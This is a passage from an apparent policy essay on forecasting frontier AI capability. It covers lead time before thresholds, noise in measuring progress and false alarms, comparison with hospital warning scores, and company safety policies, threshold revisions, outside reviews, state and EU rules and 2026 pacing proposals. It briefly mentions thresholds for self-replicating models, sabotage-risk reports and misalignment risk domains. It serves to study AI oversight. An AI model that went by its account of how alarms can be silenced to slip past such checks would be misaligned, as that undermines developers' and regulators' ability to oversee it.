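METR suggested a reason for this mismatch in a note on 5 December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the suggestion that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. METR called this a hypothesis and had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research. If the hypothesis is right, a benchmark that limits how much a model can write might hide part of the advantage of a better-pretrained model. Evaluators could check this by running older and newer models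 at several output limits and seeing whether the gap between them widens as the limit rises.

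## Whether speed and headroom add warning that levels lack

An evaluation shows how capable a model is now, but a developer also wants to know how long it has before a model reaches a threshold. In March 2024, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, recommended that AI companies pair tests of current capabilities with forecasts of future ones. The argument for reporting speed and headroom alongside the level has four premises:

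1. The value of a warning depends on its lead time compared with the time safeguards take.
2. Lead time is headroom divided by speed, so a level alone can't give it.
3. Developers can measure headroom and speed well enough.
4. Recent speed is a fair guide to the next few months.

### What lead time is worth

If safeguards take six months to build, a warning seven months before a model reaches the threshold is early enough, and one 14 months ahead is only slightly better. With four months' warning, the developer is two months short and has to pause or continue without the safeguards.

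Building protections first, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, is a good policy when a developer knows which protections it will need. Lead time still matters because stronger models need better protections. In 2026, Anthropic had to pause releases because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough.

A pause can also make up for a late warning, so one way to value lead time is to count the months of delay it avoids. In a close race, each month of delay is a serious disadvantage.

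Running the tests and making a decision take up part of the lead time. Anthropic used to allow about a month for this.

### The same headroom at two speeds

Suppose a model has sixfold headroom, meaning it will reach the threshold when effective compute has grown sixfold. By the interval formula used earlier for retesting, this headroom lasts 9.8 months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and 4.9 months if it grows 81-fold, Anthropic's example of a doubled pace. A developer that needs six months to put safeguards in place would finish 3.8 months early in the slower case and 1.1 months late in the faster one, even though the evaluation result is the same in both.

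If effective compute grows 36-fold a year, it grows sixfold in six months, and the developer is exactly on time. Anthropic roughly estimates that it grew 35-fold a year on average between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, sixfold headroom is only just enough, and a small underestimate of the speed could mean it is too little.

If work on safeguards takes six months, a developer needs threefold headroom at the slower pace and ninefold headroom at the faster one. Speed affects the decision only when headroom is between those two values. A developer with less than threefold headroom is late at either pace, and one with more than ninefold has enough time at either.

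A company could avoid measuring speed by setting its alert threshold ninefold below the capability threshold. At the slower pace, the alert would come a year ahead, six months earlier than necessary. This is a small drawback because the company can build protections early without switching them on, so a wide static buffer is a serious alternative to measuring speed.

But a wide buffer is enough only if progress is no faster than its designer assumed. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement describes progress at five times the 2024 pace. If normal growth is ninefold a year, ninefold headroom would last 2.4 months at that pace. Developers need to track the rate of progress to notice that the assumption has failed. Google could make its clause on adjusting alert thresholds much more useful by naming the rate at which it would act. If the buffer is sixfold and safeguards take six months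 to prepare, that rate would be 36-fold a year.

### Why a compute trigger is not enough

An effective-compute trigger already responds to speed, because the next test comes sooner when effective compute grows faster. This raises the question of what a separate measure of speed would add.

The trigger holds the amount of growth between tests constant, but safeguards take months to build however fast models improve. If a full assessment finds eightfold headroom and the developer retests after a fourfold increase, the model has twofold headroom left. That lasts 3.8 months at ninefold annual growth and 1.9 months at 81-fold. The trigger works as designed in both cases, but neither warning leaves enough time to build safeguards that take six months. The developer could have predicted this by dividing the headroom from the first assessment by the speed of growth.

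A trigger based on pretraining can also miss growth altogether. GPT-4o and o3, Lorica's example, had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At that rate, 22 points is about 19 months of progress.

### Noise in the measured speed

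Speed is harder to measure than level because it comes from the difference between two readings, each with its own error. If each reading has a typical error of 2 points, the difference has a typical error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. Dividing by the time between the readings gives the error in the speed, which is about 11 points a year for readings three months apart and about 3 for readings a year apart.

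Anthropic's index was rising by about 15 points a year before its growth sped up. The table shows how often a developer would detect a doubling from 15 to 30 points a year. It assumes the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the developer knows the old rate exactly, and the faster pace lasts for the whole time between readings.

| Time between readings | Error in speed (points a year) | Doublings caught with a 5% false-alarm rate | Doublings caught with a 0.3% false-alarm rate |
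|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11.3 | 37% | 8% |
| 6 months | 5.7 | 84% | 47% |
| 12 months | 2.8 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A year of data makes the alarm very reliable, but sixfold headroom lasts only 4.9 months at the doubled pace. The developer would therefore have to act on a much noisier reading from three to six months of data.

Adding readings reduces the error less than lengthening the period does. Seven monthly readings over six months reduce the error from 5.7 to 4.5 points a year, but only if their errors are independent. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent when the same benchmarks produce every reading.

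Epoch AI's published scores show how unstable short-term speeds can be. From o1-mini in September 2024 to o1 in December, the best score rose by 23 points a year. From o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the end of March 2025, it rose by 7 points a year. OpenAI's o3 came out 16 days later, and the rise to its score was equivalent to 55 points a year. Epoch AI found a steady trend of 14 points a year over the period that includes all three steps.

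If a constant bias makes every reading 5 points too low, the measured speed is still correct, but the headroom looks 5 points larger than it is. A bias that changes between readings is worse because it looks like a change in speed. For example, Google increased the number of attempts at its hacking challenges, which could have looked like faster progress.

Suppose the headroom is between 10 and 20 points, and the speed is between 15 and 30 points a year. The lead time could then be anywhere from 4 to 16 months. That range is too wide to forecast the crossing date, but it is enough to show that a developer whose safeguards take six months should start now, since the threshold could be four months away.

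### The choice of scale and tasks

*General capability and capabilities generally* raises the more basic objection that capability scales have no natural units. It compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, so they also affect the measured speed.

The choice of scale can considerably change the estimated lead time. Suppose a model's time horizon has risen from two hours to four since the last test, and experts put the threshold at 16 hours. Models will reach the threshold in two more testing periods if the horizon keeps doubling, but in six if it keeps rising by two hours each period. The best scale is usually the one on which past progress has been closest to a straight line, although this assumes the pattern will continue.

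Different measures also show different amounts of acceleration over the same period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in its index from April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. An alarm set to go off when the rate of progress doubled would not have gone off for either measure, while one set at a 50% increase would have gone off only for the index. *General capability and capabilities generally* adds that where the two measures agree, a shared measurement artefact might explain the agreement.

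The tasks in an index should resemble the danger it is meant to warn of. Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's have shown different rates of recent progress, and Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. He would watch Anthropic's more closely for signs of a feedback loop in AI research. Neither index is an obvious choice for a biological threshold.

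OpenAI has recorded pretraining loss on a fixed test set, so Cotra and Denain could fit a trend without the noise added by linking different benchmarks. Pachocki wants developers to adopt this measure so that they can compare their progress and set shared safety standards, though they would still need another measure for reinforcement learning.

### False alarms and attention

Google tracks four risk domains: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a domain that combines AI research with misalignment. A developer that checked the speed of progress in each domain every quarter would run 16 checks a year. If each check independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%.

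Real checks are not fully independent, because one unusual model can affect several domains at once. This makes a year without false alarms more likely than it would be with independent checks, but any false alarms that occur may come in groups.

To reduce the yearly chance of a false alarm to 5%, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% per check. With readings three months apart, it would then catch only 8% of real doublings.

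Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to believe a real one. Suppose the pace has doubled in one check out of 20. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 1,000 three-month checks would produce about 19 correct alarms and 48 false ones. Staff would learn that seven alarms in ten are false. They might still investigate each one, but more slowly and with fewer people, and a manager with a launch date would have a good argument for waiting. This would be sensible given such an unreliable alarm, but it would delay the response to a real acceleration.

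Hospitals have a similar problem. Wards combine measurements such as pulse and breathing rate into an early-warning score, and staff can send a rapid response team to the bedside when the score is high. Loisa, Kallonen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality* that overly sensitive thresholds for single readings may lead hospitals to overuse these teams. AI evaluators' time is also limited, and a false alarm could lead them to spend a month on an unnecessary assessment.

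A longer measuring period helps a lot. With readings six months apart and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the same 1,000 checks would produce about 24 correct alarms and three false ones. Staff could trust this alarm, although it would miss about half of the real doublings.

Headroom can also reduce the number of alarms. A domain with 100-fold headroom has more than 12 months left even at 81-fold annual growth, so a jump in measured speed there doesn't require urgent work even if it is real. If the developer raises an alarm only when the estimated lead time is shorter than the time safeguards take, it can ignore noise in domains far from their thresholds. With one domain close to its threshold instead of four, the yearly chance of a false alarm falls from 56% to 19%. An alarm based on lead time is therefore better than one based on speed alone.

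### Sudden jumps

Dividing headroom by speed gives the right lead time only if the speed stays the same. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the earlier trend in Anthropic's index. A jump of that size would cut a lead time of 9.8 months to 4.8, about as much as doubling the pace would, and could not be predicted from the speed measured beforehand. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, a forecaster admits to having completely failed to anticipate it, despite having speculated about the future pace of AI in the previous article.

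A developer can allow for jumps by adding headroom. At ninefold annual growth, it would need 7.5-fold headroom to have six months left after a five-month jump. Ninefold headroom would therefore cover either that jump or a doubling of the pace, but covering both would take about 22-fold.

A jump also makes the next estimate of speed unreliable. Anthropic's index was suddenly rising by 67 points a year when measured over the shortest period. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates that if a similar speed-up in time horizons lasted, by the end of 2026 models would complete tasks that take a person more than five years. The analysis treats this scenario as unlikely and the jump as a probable outlier.

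The longest period Anthropic tried gave 29 points a year, close to METR's November figure. The two figures agree partly because both calculations include Mythos Preview. Still, a developer that had planned around the rate from the shortest period would have expected progress more than twice as fast as METR later measured.

In its study of whether capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI tested how well past trends predict later progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, checked their predictions for the following months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. The main score was the error over the next six months, a useful period for a developer that needs six months to build safeguards.

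On three of the four measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump and then progress two to three times as fast. Recent speed therefore predicted progress well within each period but poorly when reasoning models arrived. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have used the two-line model, because reasoning models did not exist yet. Several continuously accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the test can't show which pattern will hold next.

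nostalgebraist's account of a single speed-up at each company fits the same pattern. If breaks are rare, recent speed will usually be a fair guide for six months. But safeguards are most likely to be late after a break, when the guide fails.

Speed can also fall, and it should at OpenAI if gw is right that the company's recent pretraining gains come from catching up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer increase it so quickly. Horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year later on. A tenfold gap in task length would take 25 months to close at the old rate and 12 at the new one, so a developer still using the old rate would have over a year less warning than it expected.

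### Forecasts checked against results

Forecasters can use information that a trend line leaves out, such as what companies are working on. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the outcomes with the predictions of 421 people who took an AI Digest survey. They forecast the best scores at the end of 2025 on five tests related to AI research. The last column of the table shows the actual rise divided by the rise in the median forecast, so a figure above 1 means progress was faster than expected.

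| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

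Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right. The least accurate was for hacking, where a miss is particularly worrying. If a developer had set a threshold at 62% on Cybench and expected models to reach it in December, models progressing steadily to 82% by then would have reached the threshold in about seven months, five months early.

Epoch AI suggests two reasons why forecasters missed on Cybench. Some expected the test to be hard and had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores. The miss is therefore partly evidence for using recent speed, since some of the forecasters who were wrong had ignored the trend.

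Predictions about capability thresholds were less accurate. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during the year. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and both happened. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median forecaster gave only a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high, which also happened. Many forecasters had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help.

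Forecasters made the opposite mistake about biology. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial by Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with language models would complete the three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

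The two biology results concern different models. OpenAI's rating was a company's judgement about a threshold, while the trial measured what novices did in a lab. A forecaster could have predicted every test score correctly and still been wrong about either result. A lead time to a benchmark score is therefore more trustworthy than a lead time to a real danger, because the second also depends on where the developer places the threshold on the test.

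Neither subject experts nor superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, were consistently more accurate. In the laboratory study, virologists were the least accurate group, with a median forecast of 40% for novices using language models, while superforecasters forecast 16%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters did worse than subject experts on AI progress in an earlier tournament. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. They gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

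Forecasts that assume very fast progress can be wrong in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checked a scenario in which AI automates its own research within a few years. METR's coding time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, was rising at 0.66 times the pace on the graph published with the scenario. That graph contained an error, and the actual pace was 1.04 times the central forecast of the model behind it. At 0.66 times the expected pace, six months of lead time becomes nine, so an alarm based on the faulty graph would have come early, a much less serious mistake than the one on Cybench.

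### What trends added to hospital warnings

Hospitals have tested directly whether adding a trend to a current reading improves a warning. Wards measure patients' vital signs every few hours to spot those who are getting worse, but many of the scores calculated from these signs use only the latest readings. Gonem, Taylor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* that NEWS2, the standard score in UK hospitals, ignores trends.

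*The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration* (Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson, 2016) studied 269,999 admissions to five hospitals. In 16,452 of them, the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or moved to intensive care. The researchers built statistical models on 60% of the data and tested them on the rest. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model assigned a higher risk to a patient who deteriorated than to one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Models using only current vital signs scored 0.74, and adding trends raised this to 0.78.

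The level therefore provided most of the warning. Trends added a modest improvement, though not every kind helped. Adding the slope of a vital sign improved accuracy by 0.013 on average, while adding the change since the last reading lowered it by 0.002. Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues (2019) report in *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration* that the slope covered the previous six values, with readings about four hours apart. For heart rate, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.66 with the slope and stayed at 0.63 with the latest change. This fits the calculation about noise, in which two readings close together give little information about speed.

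Brekke and colleagues screened 7,366 references and found only two eligible studies, including the one by Churpek and colleagues. They rated the certainty of the Churpek study's evidence as low and described the improvements it reported as minor. The other study suggested that worsening vital signs were linked to a higher risk of death, but its results were not statistically significant.

Later studies also found some value in trends. Loisa and colleagues followed 11,331 patients in three Finnish hospitals. Among those who died four to seven days after admission, the median warning score rose from 5 to 6 over the first three days. Among survivors it fell from 1.5 to 1. But the medians were already 3.5 points apart on the first day, and scores rose in some survivors and fell in some patients who died. The researchers could not set a bedside threshold for a dangerous trend. The review *Modifications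 to the National Early Warning Score 2* describes three studies that improved NEWS2's predictions by adding trend data. One of them added only the highest score from the previous 24 hours.

The comparison with AI has limits. Churpek and colleagues had thousands of bad outcomes from which to learn which trends predicted harm. AI developers have very few threshold crossings to learn from, and they often disagree about whether a crossing has happened. Nurses can also take six readings in a day, while a developer may need a year or more to collect six comparable readings of its best models.

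Another difference between patients and AI models could make speed more valuable to a developer than to a ward. Most patients recover, so a doctor mainly needs to know whether a patient will get worse, and the current level is good evidence about that. The best models keep improving, so a developer mainly needs to know when they will reach the threshold, and the current level is much less informative about that without the speed.

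## Responses to an alarm and changes to its definition

When a capability alarm goes off at an AI company, the company decides what happens next, whereas a high warning score on a hospital ward brings a team to the bedside. The company usually also decides whether the alarm has gone off and whether to change its definition.

A rule can require a company to investigate, disclose what it knows or delay its work. Delay costs far more than investigation, so it needs stronger evidence. In the earlier example of speed readings taken three months apart, about seven in ten alarms were false. That rate is far too high to justify stopping a training run at every alarm, but checking each one might be worth a few days of an evaluator's time.

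### What companies have promised to do

The table shows the duties in the current policies of Google and Anthropic.

| Event | Investigate | Disclose | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Google model reaches an alert threshold | Assess how close it is to the Critical Capability Level (CCL) | No duty | No fixed duty |
| A Google model reaches a CCL | Assess the remaining risk and write a safety case | "Aim" to inform governments if a material risk remains unmitigated | Hold the release until an internal body accepts the risk |
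| An Anthropic model crosses the automated-research threshold | Analyse the risk in a Risk Report | Obtain a public outside review if the report is significantly redacted | Delay in two competitive situations |

Google's duty to disclose is weak, because its framework doesn't require it to tell any government that a model has reached a CCL if Google considers its own protections adequate. The duty to delay covers release and, for the AI research CCLs, risky internal uses such as automating that research. Development can continue if the model's weights are secure enough. However, Google can count its security as adequate if it matches what other developers give similar models, which is a low bar if security is weak across the industry.

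Anthropic must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company's conduct. This improves on METR's May review, which Anthropic had the right to veto.

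Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can do so or no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that kind of argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

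Neither situation covers a close race against rivals whose precautions are weak or unknown, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic limits its commitment to these two situations because it expects that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will determine how fast AI advances. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the alarm alone doesn't oblige it to.

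Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the threshold exposed a gap in these rules. The rules apply to a model that has crossed the threshold, but the announcement was about the company's overall progress. Read literally, the policy may therefore still not require an outside review. Anthropic should settle this before its next Risk Report.

### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. The decision needs approval from both only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

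The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves these changes after consulting the Trust. The executives therefore help decide whether an alarm has gone off and what will trigger future ones.

At Anthropic, at least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed its procedures, though not whether it made good decisions. Google refers only to the "appropriate governance function" without naming its members.

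Companies sometimes act before they are sure a model has crossed a threshold. The Axios article *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

### How developers have changed their alarms

A developer can silence an alarm by moving its trigger point, retiring the test it relies on or rewriting its definition. Google's current framework allows the company to move an alert threshold if a model sets it off while still far from the critical capability level (CCL).

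When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it set aside its saturated AI-research tasks and stopped reporting those with a maximum score. This was reasonable, but no result on these tasks could have triggered the alarm, because a low score counted as evidence of safety and a high score led Anthropic to retire the test. The high scores made Anthropic less confident but created no new duty.

Anthropic has also changed several definitions and the safeguards attached to them:

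- In October 2024, it replaced a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help. Crossing the old threshold required stricter safeguards. Reaching the new checkpoint only prompts more tests and faster preparation.
- In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its stricter security standard has to stop. It first activated the standard that same month.
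- In May 2026, it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- In July 2026, it added a second baseline to its acceleration threshold, which made the threshold harder to cross.

The May 2026 change made the threshold harder to meet in one way and easier in another. A model now has to replace scarce experts, not just help attackers significantly. But the new threshold also includes weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, while the old one applied only to weapons that could do far more. Constantin reports that by August, Anthropic thought its models might give relevant attackers significant help without meeting the new threshold. A company applying the old wording might have reached a different conclusion.

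### Learning or evasion

In its explanation of the February 2026 policy, Anthropic said that capability levels set in advance had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Keeping the original definitions after learning all this would mean ignoring evidence.

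Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes need to loosen a rule, because otherwise they could never risk writing a strict one. But he argues that a commitment matters most when the company thinks crossing a threshold shouldn't count, since a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. He now expects the leading developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss. If he is right, these developers are deciding case by case, and outsiders can learn little from the thresholds about what a company will do.

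Whether a company gave its reasons before it had something to gain is one kind of evidence that could help distinguish a change based on learning from one meant to evade the threshold. In April, seven weeks before it revised the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic announced that it would probably do so. However, it also admitted then that many of its models already met the old wording on a very literal reading. A company would be more convincing if it published the conditions for loosening a threshold when it first set the threshold.

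Fixed baselines also help. OpenAI compares the speed of progress with 2024, a baseline that stays the same even if the company's expectations change. A company that needs a new definition could report its verdicts under both the old and new versions for a year. Readers could then see whether the revision changed any verdicts and, if it did, judge the reasons for themselves.

The direction of the changes is weaker evidence. Most of the changes listed above loosened something, whereas a company that is learning should sometimes tighten its rules, as Anthropic did in March 2025 when it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. But if the earliest thresholds were too cautious, a company that was honestly learning would also loosen its rules more often than it tightened them.

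The best evidence that Anthropic was not trying to evade the alarm is that it announced it had met its acceleration threshold only four months after making the threshold harder to cross. A company trying to avoid the alarm would have kept quiet or changed the definition again. But Anthropic made the announcement in a stock-market filing, where misleading investors is illegal, so securities law may partly explain the disclosure.

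### What outside reviewers saw

Outside review is most valuable when a company can't publish its evidence. Anthropic did not publish the interviews behind its explanation of the jump at Claude Mythos Preview. It said it had given outside reviewers "additional detail" and referred readers to the system card's section on external testing. That section describes tests of the model by METR, Epoch AI and others, but not what Anthropic told any of them about the cause of the jump.

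METR's May review did not independently check Anthropic's explanation, because it covered only earlier models and, as METR pointed out, did not apply to Mythos Preview. In METR's November assessment, most of the staff involved thought AI had probably caused most of a speed-up that included Mythos Preview. Their view may be compatible with Anthropic's, since later models also contributed to the speed-up, but it shows why Anthropic's explanation needed an independent check.

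Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* urged Anthropic to publish its reasoning on another part of the argument or let third parties review it privately. On the post's understanding of a public model by the AI Futures Project, doubling the pace of progress would require only about an eightfold acceleration of research labour, far less than the 40-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's estimates implied.

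METR's account of a 2025 pilot review is a better example of disclosure. METR listed the private material Anthropic had shared, which included the unredacted report on sabotage risk, a draft critique by the company's own stress-testing team and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on Claude Opus 4. Readers can use such a list to judge how much weight to give a reviewer's agreement.

Anthropic's Trust can now demand an outside review of any Risk Report. It had not demanded one for the August report when Constantin and Mowshowitz wrote about that report, though METR later reviewed the section on automated research.

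### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to report speed and headroom. Companies that sign it make three relevant commitments:

- **Trigger points.** They define points during a model's life at which they will run extra, lighter tests. A developer can base these on time, training compute or stages of development, so a six-month schedule and a fourfold increase in compute would both qualify.
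- **Safety margins.** When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they leave a margin for later gains in capability, weak elicitation and errors in past assessments.
- **Timelines.** They estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest risk tier that their models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions.

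The code doesn't require developers to measure their rate of progress, but successive timelines can reveal a change in speed. Suppose a developer estimates in January that it will reach the next tier in 12 months, and in June that it will do so in four. The expected time from January has fallen from 12 months to nine, so either progress is about a third faster than the developer assumed, or the developer misjudged how much progress the next tier required. The EU's AI Office would see both estimates, but the public might see only a summary.

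Large developers covered by California's Senate Bill 53 must publish their frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These internal-use summaries are useful for monitoring AI research, where a speed-up would start inside the company. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the explanation can come after the change.

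Even that duty may not cover changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company uses a separate framework to comply with the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. These incidents are events such as serious harm or loss of control, so a capability alarm alone doesn't trigger the reporting requirement.

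Neither state requires developers to report how fast capability is growing or when they expect to reach the next threshold. California could get much of this information by adding an EU-style timeline to the quarterly summaries. A shared format would be harder to agree on. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison that runs to June 2026, finds a loose consensus on the broad outlines of regulation but continuing disagreement over definitions and scope.

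### Proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. He changed his mind because of the speed of progress, although Anthropic's own acceleration alarm had not yet gone off. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

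Amodei's November essay turned this into a plan for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the plan's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access inside companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

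The effect of this wait would grow as progress sped up. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months, and a 90-day wait adds its full length to each cycle. The cycle lengthens to nine months, so progress runs at two-thirds of its former speed. If AI help has shortened the cycle to two months, the same wait lengthens it to five, and progress runs at 40% of its speed without the wait. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep helping during the wait.

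Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days. In the same example, this wait would slow progress to about 93% of its former speed with the six-month cycle and 81% with the two-month cycle. The wait would give evaluators some time with a new model but do little to slow the company down.

A fixed wait has one advantage over Anthropic's acceleration threshold, because nobody has to prove that progress has doubled or that AI is the cause. But someone still has to decide which models count as much stronger. If the wait applied only when a model was much stronger than the one just before it, a company could avoid the wait by improving in small steps. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a full wait.

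### Objections to the pacing plans

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios. The charge is that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. It is more plausible for audits and resident evaluators, which would burden a small company more than Anthropic. It is less plausible for a wait for much stronger models, because that would fall mainly on the leader and give rivals time to catch up.

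*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, not an approval system, to discipline AI companies. Liability lets each company choose its own precautions, which may be more efficient for ordinary harms. It works poorly for catastrophic ones, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns and the payment would come too late. Sacks is also less worried about the danger. He said, "I think this is becoming a panic," in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

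In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to give outsiders control over the definitions and measurements, though it doesn't show that the proposed limits are wrong. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September addresses part of this concern by calling on the leading developers to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties can verify, alongside government action.

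Others think the plan is much too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the US is serious about a deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each new model could help governments start negotiating but could not replace an agreement.
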